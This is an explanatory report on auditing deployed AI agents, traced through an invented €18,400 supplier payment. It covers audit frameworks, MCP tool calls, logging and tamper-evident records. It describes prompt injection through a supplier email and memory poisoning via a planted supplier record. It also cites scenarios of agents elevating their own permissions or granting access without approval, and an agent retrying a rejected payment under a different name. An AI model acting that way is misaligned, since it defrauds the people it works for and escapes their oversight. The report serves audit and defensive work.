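# Auditing deployed AI agents: memory, tools, identity and model provenance

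## What a deployed AI agent consists of and what an audit of it is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A language model on its own only produces text, so it can draft a payment instruction but cannot pay anyone. Companies turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software, such as a store of facts from earlier work, connections to email and payment systems, and the credentials to use them. An audit of an agent is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a finding that someone is accountable for. Auditors have long examined accounts and computer systems this way, but agents are harder to audit because their parts belong to several organisations, change at different times and leave records in different places.

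"Limited" supervision is a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) starts from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an agent as any automated system that senses and responds to its environment and works towards a goal. Because that definition would include a thermostat, the paper ranks systems by how far they pursue complex goals without supervision. A procurement agent that matches invoices and raises exceptions with no approval in between ranks high. A program that scores applications for a human to decide ranks low, and Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an ordinary audit of its model enough.

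### One payment, step by step

In an invented example, a pump manufacturer (the buyer) runs a purchasing agent that reads supplier emails, remembers supplier details, pays invoices through a connected tool and hands some tasks to another company's agent. The agent receives an email from a bearings supplier with an invoice for €18,400 and a request to pay it into a new bank account.

A mail provider hosts the mailbox. The buyer runs a program that fetches the message and passes its text to the model, joined with the buyer's standing instructions in one stretch of text. This allows prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. If the email adds that account changes from this supplier need no confirmation, a clerk would find the sentence suspicious, but the agent may treat it as a rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse a closely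 related case, in which a supplier's note leads a procurement agent to suppress an exception it should have raised.

Next the agent looks up the supplier. The model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the buyer's program saves facts in a database and puts the ones that seem relevant back into the model's text in later sessions. These saved facts are the agent's persistent memory. The buyer operates the database, though it may rent it from a software vendor. On this Tuesday the database returns the supplier's old account number, the thirty-day payment terms and a note from March that the finance manager wants a phone call before any change of account. The database could also fail to return the note, and nothing in the model's text would show that it was missing.

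The model, which runs on the model provider's computers, then picks an action. A tool is a program or service an agent can call, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. The buyer connects its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol for linking agents to tools and data sources. When the project announced the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

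Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the buyer's application, which holds the conversation and enforces the buyer's rules. Each client runs inside the host and connects to a single server, which offers the tools. Here the server is the payment company's. The client requests a list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a formal list of its parameters. The model reads the list, chooses the payment tool and writes out a payee, an account number and an amount. The client then sends this to the server as a request.

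The buyer decides whether a person sees the request first. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them by itself. The specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require ("MUST") that a human always be able to refuse a call, and it prescribes no particular way of asking for confirmation. The buyer has switched off confirmation for anything under €20,000.

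The request needs a credential, so the client attaches an access token, a string of characters that represents the buyer's account and certain permissions. The token might allow payments to any supplier but not changes to the spending limit. The payment company can tailor its list of tools to the token, so that an agent with narrow permissions isn't shown tools it can't use. The request also carries the name and version of the client software. Neither the token nor the software details identify the employee who wanted the payment, if there was one.

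The payment company's server checks the permissions and parameters, moves the money and returns a short result. By design, an MCP server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the buyer's data but makes the payment harder to reconstruct later. The payment company can prove the transfer but has no record of the email that led to it, while the buyer has the email and the model's text but only the result from the payment company. If the payment takes two calls, one to draft it and one to release it, the July version of MCP has no session that links them. The first call returns an identifier, and the model copies it into the second.

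The receipt still has to be filed. The buyer pays a bookkeeping firm whose own agent files documents, and the purchasing agent reaches that agent through A2A, an open standard for communication between agents of different makers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks without a human arranging the handoff. The bookkeeping firm's agent has its own model, memory and tools, none of which the buyer can inspect. The delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and services through which authority for an action passed, now runs from whoever first told the purchasing agent to pay invoices to the bookkeeping firm's filing system.

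At the end, the finance manager sees only that the invoice was paid and the receipt filed. The manager would see the same thing if the new bank account belonged to a thief. *AgentAudit* (2026), which proposes a framework for tracing failures through an agent's run, explains more generally that checking the final response no longer establishes whether an agent is reliable, because planners, memories, tools, execution environments and communication protocols can each fail.

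### Criteria, evidence, auditor and finding

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition from a standard of the engineering body IEEE, in which an audit is "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and the like. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit more broadly as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the result to the people concerned. The broader definition includes not only compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed standard, but also what the paper calls risk audits, which use open questions to examine how a system might fail.

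For Tuesday's payment, the criterion could be the buyer's rule that nobody pays a changed account until a named employee has phoned the supplier. The evidence would be the email, the memory entries the agent retrieved, the tool call with its parameters, any record of a phone call, and the payment company's record of the transfer. The auditor must come from outside the team that runs the agent, either from the buyer's internal audit department or from an outside firm. Software may help gather and test the evidence, but Ghanem and Al-Bander insist that the audit opinion be signed by a named human with the authority to withhold it.

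The finding is that the payment followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that there is not enough evidence to decide. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the third case as a separate outcome. It uses the word "auditability" to mean that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to decide whether a rule was followed.

Companies already do several things that resemble an audit. One is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model or agent on prepared tasks and scores the results. The buyer might send its agent two hundred fake invoices, some with injected instructions, and learn that it pays three of them wrongly. This is useful to know before launch, but it doesn't show whether Tuesday's invoice went wrong in the same way.

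Live monitoring tracks the agent as it works and raises an alarm or blocks an action. It can prevent a financial loss, which an audit the following month cannot. Nian and colleagues respond to the objection that blocking therefore matters more than auditing. They argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. When an employee overrides a block, it must also be possible to find out who did so and why.

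Ordinary logging records events without assessing them. Nirupam Samanta, writing for ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, imagines an agent that raises its own permissions for half an hour to finish a job. The auditors find a single line that reads "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." The entry is accurate, but there is no ticket or approver, so the auditors cannot tell from it whether the agent was entitled to raise its permissions. A log becomes part of an audit trail, the preserved record from which an auditor reconstructs events, only if it keeps the context needed to apply the audit criterion. For example, an auditor could not check the buyer's rule about changed accounts from a line reading "payment sent, success" with no account number.

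### What the older frameworks examine

When Raji and colleagues wrote, outside researchers were exposing faults in products already on sale, such as face-analysis systems with much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Such audits happen after the harm, so Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit that the developer's own staff carry out before launch. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt, then map the people and components involved. They collect documents such as model cards, which record a model's performance and intended uses. Then they try to make the system fail and weigh the results against the company's declared principles. One of the two invented test cases is a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and Raji and colleagues accept that cancelling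 that project may be the right result. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit.

An audit like this would have helped the buyer, because somebody would have asked, before the first invoice, why payments under €20,000 needed no confirmation. But its main work ends at launch, and the finance manager is asking about a particular Tuesday some months later.

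The framework from Mökander and colleagues covers more of what happens after launch. It separates governance audits of the company that develops a language model, model audits of the model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it, and application audits of the products that others build on it. Application audits check that a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and then follow the product's effects on people, with some monitoring after release.

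It does not extend to the buyer, though. The "audit trail" that Mökander and colleagues ask for documents how the provider developed the model. They also considered governance audits for downstream developers, but set the idea aside because so many separate actors build on the same models that the audits would be hard to carry out. The buyer is one of those actors, since it chose the memory database, the spending threshold and the permissions on the token. Their application audits work mostly from a product's inputs and outputs and need little access to its internals.

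Raji and colleagues write that when companies automated their bookkeeping in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". After the Equity Funding scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine those systems directly. An application audit that compares the purchasing agent's incoming emails with its outgoing payments would similarly audit around the agent.

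| Step of the payment | What the 2020 and 2023 frameworks reach | What they leave unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email arrives | Tests of how the model reacts to hostile or unexpected text | Whether this email contained an instruction and the agent followed it |
| Agent recalls supplier details | Nothing specific to stored memory | Which entries came back, and who wrote them |
| Model chooses a tool call | The model's general abilities and limits; the product's intended purpose | Which tools were on offer that day, and what parameters the model filled in |
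| Client presents a credential | The model provider's own licence and access terms | Whose authority the token carried, and how far it extended |
| Payment system acts | Effects on people, seen through the product's outputs | Whether the transfer matched what anyone at the buyer had approved |
| Second agent files the receipt | The bookkeeping firm's product, if someone commissions an audit of it | The handoff between the two companies |

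Nian and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that both frameworks address development processes, organisations and models, but not the issues that arise once a model takes actions, delegates tasks and deals with outside services. This gap is no reason to discard the earlier work, because a badly governed provider or a weak model would still harm the buyer, and an audit of a single payment would be a poor way to discover either problem.

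### Four further questions

If the €18,400 did go to a thief, the cause could be an email from three weeks earlier that planted a false entry in the agent's memory, so an auditor has to find out what the agent remembered. *AgentAudit* includes memory in its list of parts, but methods for examining it are limited. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that there is little work on reconstructing which stored records justified an action, and that the existing work is shallow.

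Alternatively, the memory may have been sound, but the token allowed payments to accounts that nobody had vetted. The auditor therefore needs to establish which tools the agent could reach at the time, since MCP lets a server change its list of tools and the answer may differ from one day to the next. The auditor also needs to know who the agent was acting for. A valid token shows that the buyer's account made the request, but not whether anyone with the right to approve it had done so.

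An audit also has to establish which model the agent was using. If the provider had replaced the model over the weekend, the buyer's tests from the spring would describe a system that no longer existed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit procedure begins by recording the agent's memory, its tools and permissions, its identities and delegation chain, and the model family and version actually used at run time.

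Writers on agent audits disagree about where to begin. Samanta would extend existing audit controls to agents, registering each one like any other account and keeping its logic under version control. Nian and colleagues would start with the people who build agents, because auditors cannot recreate evidence that a system never captured. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every audit to grade the independence of its auditor and its evidence, because an auditor that runs on the same model as the agent is likely to miss what the agent missed.

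## The case for extending existing standards and controls

Criminals were emailing companies false bank details for their suppliers long before companies connected language models to payment systems. Auditors know the defence, which is to phone the supplier on a number the company already had and have a second person release the payment. If the buyer's agent sent €18,400 to a thief without that phone call, an auditor who had never heard of prompt injection could still find that a payment control had failed.

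Supporters of extending existing standards think most questions about agents are familiar ones, because auditors have tested accounts, permissions and suppliers for decades. An agent is software with an account that somebody opened and permissions that somebody granted. It depends on suppliers, such as the model provider and the payment company, that the buyer should have vetted.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, applies this view by instructing its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent adds to a bank's credit, compliance or operational risk, the bank should manage the added risk within that existing category. Most of the framework's sixteen components, including vendor risk, testing and internal audit, would be familiar to any bank examiner. The OCC also suggests ranking systems by the harm a failure could cause,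 regardless of technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may therefore rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The purchasing agent deserves close attention under this ranking, even if its model is modest. The OCC still had to write new material because its existing principles on model risk exclude generative and agentic models.

Extending existing standards and controls also preserves the institutions that give audit findings their weight. A certifier can lose its accreditation, and an accountant who signs a false opinion can lose a licence. Laws can also require independent audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention that New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is written for the audit and risk assurance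 committees that UK public bodies already have.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a commentary in the National Law Review, gives the example of the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework was voluntary, but within eighteen months it had appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement. The commentary predicts that regulators will also copy standards on agents into their rules, and that plaintiffs will cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. It also cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee, in which only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents go live with full security approval. If that figure is even roughly right, many companies are skipping controls they already have, and new ones would not help them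 much.

### What the main instruments examine

Suppose a large customer asks the buyer to prove that its purchasing agent is under control. The buyer could produce several kinds of document that support quite different conclusions.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company runs its AI. A certifier checks whether the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls, put people in charge of them and followed up on problems. If so, the company receives a certificate that its management system conforms to the standard. The company decides which activities the certificate covers and must justify any controls it leaves out. The certifier may examine the purchasing agent as an example, but it certifies only how the company manages AI and gives no opinion on individual payments, such as Tuesday's.

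A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, specifies who may audit and certify these management systems. The standard is a large part of the case for extension because it makes the certifier answerable to someone else. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, its independence rules cover impartiality, meaning the certifier's freedom from conflicting interests. They do not cover whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the client's agent, or whether the client could have altered the evidence.

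SOC 2 comes from the American accountancy profession. An independent accountant examines the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as the payment company in the example, and issues a report with a formal opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

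The payment company could give the buyer a clean, accurate Type 2 report covering the months in question. The company's server checked the token and the parameters, which were both valid, and sent the money where the request directed. The failure happened on the buyer's side, which the accountant had no reason to examine.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies also use. Control AC-06, for example, is "least privilege", the rule that an account gets only the access its work requires. An organisation starts from a baseline, a preselected set of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and adjusts it. Assessors then test the controls, and in the federal government a senior official decides, based on their report, whether the system may operate. The catalogue does not itself provide for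 an audit opinion or a certificate.

### Where NIST's work on agents stands

NIST adapts the catalogue to particular technologies through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) explains how it intends to develop overlays for AI, assuming that an organisation already runs a security programme with the moderate baseline in place. Staff match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and their mitigations, to controls in the catalogue and note which controls the baseline already includes. They then tailor the selected controls, for instance by recommending a parameter, changing the wording or adding technical guidance.

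The outline does this for least privilege. Its draft guidance calls for minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", while an ordinary reading of the control might cover only employees and their accounts. An overlay for agents could go further and advise that a purchasing agent's token should work only for bank accounts that a person has approved. That would have stopped Tuesday's payment, whatever the email contained. NIST has also invited suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks, so the method can still work if some problems with agents have no older counterpart.

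NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, even in draft. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. NIST then aimed to issue a first public draft, on one use case, early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had instead produced an outline that covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. In the outline, NIST planned to release the first full drafts by the end of June, cover agents in the fifth and last volume, and finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

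At the start of December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the January outline was the latest draft on it. The most recent update, on 20 October, changed the project's name, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026, is a broader and looser programme. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. It also works to remove barriers to shared agent protocols, researches agent authentication and develops security evaluations. On the same page, NIST invited comments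 on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It last updated the page the day after the launch.

NIST staff are also publishing a series on agent identity that includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents and gives them their own index. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft matters for the overlays because NIST uses such a taxonomy to select their controls.

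In October NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a straightforward extension of existing standards, since it builds the practices on NIST's cybersecurity framework and refers to its controls throughout. One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

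The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. The buyer's case fits this definition badly. If a thief's email induced the payment, an adversary did direct it, and the buyer would have to treat the matter as an ordinary cyberattack, which may well be right. The guidelines for ordinary cyberattacks are due for change too, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating them among the key areas for future work.

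### Guidance and certification for agents

Samanta's ISACA article is one practitioner's advice, not a formal ISACA standard, but it is specific about what to record. Samanta recommends logging whether a human, an application or an agent initiated each action, and why. The log should also include the inputs, the path to the decision and the alternatives the agent rejected.

One scenario in the article strains this approach. An agent that adjusts computing capacity to demand creates hundreds of containers (small, isolated environments for running programs) overnight, each with its own identity. They have no named owner, and they disappear before the company's access-management tools can register them. A registration process that works for employees, who stay for years, is unlikely to work here unless software registers each container as it is created. Samanta presents this as one of several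 scenarios in which agents break "traditional audit models", and asks for real-time monitoring and new workflows. These remedies are still recognisable as access control, though they work much faster.

The demand for reasons is harder to satisfy. In another of Samanta's scenarios, an agent gives a new assistant access to a knowledge system without approval and explains that the access was necessary for the user's objective. A log with a field for reasons would record this explanation, but the auditor would still need a record of approval from outside the agent, as with the agent that raised its own permissions.

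Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists four dimensions: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. For the buyer, bounding the risk could mean a lower limit for payments to changed accounts, and accountability could mean a named manager who answers for the €20,000 threshold.

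Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents obtained from a third party. The buyer could not excuse the payment by blaming its software vendor. An auditor could draw criteria from the framework, although following it does not in itself produce an audit opinion.

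Companies that want a certificate for an agent, and not just for their management of AI, can use AIUC-1. Its sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also sells insurance for agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need both the certificate and the insurance. It also has a financial reason to certify strictly, because it will have to pay claims if it certifies careless customers. That reason doesn't apply to harms the policy excludes.

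The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, is for public-sector teams and does not address agents separately. It implements the risk process of the Orange Book, the government's general manual on risk management. Teams work through questions under headings such as security, accountability and technical robustness, score each risk, choose treatments and reassess as the system changes. The toolkit is a self-assessment and does not require an opinion from anyone outside the team, though some suggested treatments call for independent testers.

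### What the documents cover

The table shows how three of these documents cover the four parts of an agent that an auditor most needs to examine. None of them is binding, so "recommended" is the strongest mark. "Implied" means an auditor could reasonably interpret a more general measure as covering the point. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 have no row because their coverage in a given audit depends heavily on the scope and controls the client has chosen.

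| Document | Memory | Tools | Identity | Model provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Implied: a question on how the team controls its data set in live use | Implied: testing and contract checks for third-party software | Absent for agents; recommended for the people responsible | Recommended: a model inventory and records of training-data sources |
| Samanta's ISACA article | Implied: logging of the inputs to each decision | Recommended: limits on what the agent can access or create | Recommended: registration, and a log of who initiated each action | Implied: version control for the agent's logic |
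| NIST's outline for predictive AI | Implied: protection of stored information | Implied: least privilege for services and models | Implied: access rights for services and models as well as users | Recommended: proposed controls on provenance and component authenticity |

Memory is the only column with no "recommended" entries. To see what that can lead to, suppose the buyer uses the UK toolkit to score the risk that its agent pays a fraudster. The toolkit rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A loss of €18,400 falls in the £10,000 to £50,000 band, which has an impact score of 2. The team puts the likelihood between 20% and 50%, which has a score of 3, so the risk scores 6.

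The team then applies two of the suggested treatments. Outside experts attack the agent with fake invoices. The team also logs the system's "processes, outcomes, and impacts", which the team takes to mean every email received and every payment made. Because the agent refuses all the fake invoices, the team lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 2, and closes the entry.

But the experts ran each test with a fresh copy of the memory database, so none of them planted a false supplier record and waited three weeks. The log also doesn't show what the database returned to the model. A reviewer of the workbook would find the risk identified, scored and treated as recommended, even though nobody had looked at any memory entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly object that the toolkit lets a team record such treatments as applied, and lower its score, while the operator can still rewrite the logs.

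Supporters of extending existing standards can answer that the buyer's team used an adequate tool poorly. The toolkit describes its list of questions as a starting point that teams are expected to add to. One question is how the team will "monitor and control the data set in live deployment", and an agent's memory is such a data set. Auditors also have a close precedent in the supplier master file, the list of approved suppliers and their bank details in an ordinary accounting system. They routinely test who changed an entry, when, and with whose approval. They could run the same tests on an agent's memory database now, without waiting for NIST's fifth volume.

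This is a good answer for the bank details. The buyer could even keep account numbers in its accounting system, give the agent read-only access, and let the auditors run their usual tests. It is less convincing for the rest of the agent's memory. The March note about phoning the finance manager is a sentence in a database, and the agent may have written others like it by summarising emails, without a clerk entering them or a manager approving them. Even a perfect history of changes would show only what the database contained on Tuesday, not whether the March note reached the model before the decision to pay. To check that, the auditor needs a record of what the database returned, which the buyer's program must have saved at the time.

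## The case for building agents that keep auditable records

If the buyer's program discarded the database results when Tuesday's session ended, no auditor can recover them. Because information can be lost this way, Nian and colleagues want designers to treat good records as a basic requirement, alongside accuracy and safety.

Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They call a system accountable if someone can determine whether the agent followed the rules and, if it did not, who is responsible. If they are right, a certificate or control catalogue cannot replace a missing record, although an auditor could use either to demand that the company start keeping one.

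### The five-part verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the audited action, c is its context, ν is the verdict under a stated rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. A complete result for Tuesday might be that the agent released €18,400 to a new account (s), on the first attempt and without asking anyone (c), in breach of the rule on changed accounts (ν), on the authority of a token the finance department had issued (r), according to a log in which every entry is signed (σ).

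Each item depends on a separate condition. The paper proposes two measures for each condition. The first is whether the evidence exists, and the second is either how good it is or how much work it takes to use.

| Item | Condition | Does the evidence exist? | How good or usable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record | Share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
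| c | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record | Total length of the missing phases |
| ν | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | Delay between a breach and the time the record reveals it |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain recovered |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the record |

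The relevant actions are those a rule might apply to, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and delegations. The record does not need to include every internal state of the model.

A log can do well on one measure in a pair and badly on the other. A log that lists every tool call but omits the parameters has perfect coverage of actions and almost no detail about them. If four links connect each payment to the person who authorised it, and the log always preserves three, the average chain length is three but the share of complete chains is zero.

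Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar condition. Suppose the payment company rejected the agent's first attempt because the account holder's name did not match, and the agent retried with a different name. A log of only the successful transfer would make this workaround look like a routine payment. Nian and colleagues find that existing tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as separate phases.

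The paper defends its choice of five conditions by arguing that each can fail while the others hold, and that other candidates either reduce to these five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. It does not claim a formal proof. A system counts as auditable when its measures reach thresholds that each company sets, and the paper gives no guidance on how high these should be. Two companies with identical logs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether their agents are auditable.

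### Ten actions and five rules

On Tuesday the purchasing agent took ten relevant actions. It fetched the email, opened the attached invoice, and looked up the supplier in its memory and then in the accounting system. It drafted the payment, released it, saved the new account number in memory, and marked the invoice as paid. It then sent the receipt to the bookkeeping firm's agent and emailed a summary to the finance manager.

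The buyer's program logs every call to an outside tool or agent, with its parameters and result. But it handles the memory database itself and doesn't log the lookup or the new entry. It therefore logs 8 of the 10 actions, so action coverage is 80%.

The buyer has five rules that an auditor could check against this log.

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount paid matches the invoice | Invoice amount, amount paid | Complied |
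| The payee is on the approved supplier list | Payee, result of the accounting lookup | Complied |
| The bookkeeping firm receives only receipts | Content of the message to its agent | Complied |
| A named employee phones the supplier and approves any payment to a changed account | Account paid, account on file, approval | Undecidable |
| The person who ordered the goods does not approve the invoice | Person who ordered, approval | Undecidable |

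The log has enough information to decide three of the five rules (60%). The other two are undecidable because the log has no field for who approved a payment and when.

Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule is undecidable if even one field it requires is missing from every log entry that could help to decide it. This follows because deciding the rule requires each field to appear in at least one of those entries.

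They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. If the buyer also logged the two memory operations, action coverage would rise to 100%, but the share of decidable rules would stay at 60%. Keeping the log for ten years wouldn't change that share either. Adding a single approval field would make all five rules decidable, provided that the program filled it in reliably. Otherwise, a blank field might mean either that nobody phoned the supplier or that somebody did and nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity about phases missing from a log, and leave it as an open problem.

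The share of decidable rules can be too low because the proposition treats the required fields as fixed. If a rule requires approval for payments above €20,000, an auditor who sees a payment of €18,400 knows that the rule did not apply, even without an approval field. The share can also make a company look better than it should. Dropping the two undecidable rules would raise the buyer's score to 100%, and by the paper's convention a company with no rules also scores 100%.

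The method also covers only structural rules, which a program can check from fields. Nian and colleagues leave for later research any rules that depend on what a text means, such as a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. In the example, none of the five rules checks whether the March note reached the model, which matters to the finance manager more than anything else in the log, so no score based on these rules would reveal the gap.

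### Hash chains and signatures

A log is weak evidence if the people being audited can edit it. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

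A hash chain relies on digests. A digest is a short string computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different string. Each entry's digest covers the entry and the digest before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry, H is the digest function and ‖ joins the two pieces. If someone edits the account number in Tuesday's entry, that entry's digest changes and no longer matches the one Wednesday's first entry depends on. But an insider who can rewrite the whole file could also recalculate every later digest. To prevent this, the company can regularly send the latest digest to an outsider, or have someone else sign the entries. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, the platform that runs the log signs the entries with a key the agent cannot access. Signing an old log protects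 it only from then on, since someone may have altered it earlier.

A less obvious weakness of hash chains is that they still pass verification after losing their newest entries, because the remaining links match. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured how often this happens with a checkpoint that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The checkpoint saves each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot save the decision.

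Shaw tested 13 ways of crashing, freezing, slowing or cutting off the checkpoint and the services it depends on. The tests covered 155,946 requests in 70 runs, including five runs without a fault. Shaw then compared the chain with the callers' own records of the answers they had received. Every decision that a caller had received was in the chain exactly once. In five more runs, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were on disk, and then crashed it. Seven decisions that callers had already received were missing from the chains, at least one in each run, but all five chains still passed verification.

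The four-level scale would rate both versions of the checkpoint the same, so a buyer who asks a vendor only about hash chains and signatures would miss the difference. Shaw also found 4,548 decisions that reached the caller more than two seconds after the request, by which time the standard client software would have stopped waiting. Under the strict setting, that software then refuses the call, even though the chain records that the checkpoint allowed it. An entry allowing Tuesday's payment would therefore not prove that the money moved, so the auditor would still need the payment company's record. One person built both the system and the test and ran everything on a single laptop, so other systems may fail in ways these tests did not produce.

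### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues distinguish three times at which a company can act, and offer one set of evidence for each. Before launch, the company can inspect an agent's code but not its behaviour. While the agent runs, the company can observe and record its actions. Afterwards, it can only reconstruct what happened from whatever evidence survives.

The pre-launch evidence comes from Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. It scanned six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, rating 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat these findings as indirect evidence about record-keeping, reasoning that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

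This is plausible but indirect. A tool that runs any command the model writes is dangerous but could still log every command in full, while a secure tool might log nothing. A more direct test would have been to count how many of the six projects record approvals, retries and parameters. The number 617 is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions.

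Better evidence comes from run-time tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call, searches its parameters for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are short compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

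Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but it could still miss others. Even for a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, and these attacks were a curated set. For an audit, the records matter more than the blocking, and Aegis produced detailed, protected records with little delay. Its main gap is in tracing responsibility, because it identifies the session and the component that made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. For Tuesday, the records would show that the purchasing agent called the payment tool, but not necessarily who had told it to pay invoices.

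The third set of evidence covers cases where the logs are missing. Implicit execution tracing slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor who holds the keys can later infer which agent probably wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for the other methods tested. The drop from the first figure to the second doesn't measure how much accuracy the method lost, because one counts tokens and the other counts agents.

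Neither figure would help the buyer much. The method might show which agent wrote the summary to the finance manager, but not whether anyone phoned the supplier. Nian and colleagues agree that it cannot check rules or repair a log that someone has altered. It also works only if someone built it into the agents beforehand, which fits their argument that auditors cannot add evidence later.

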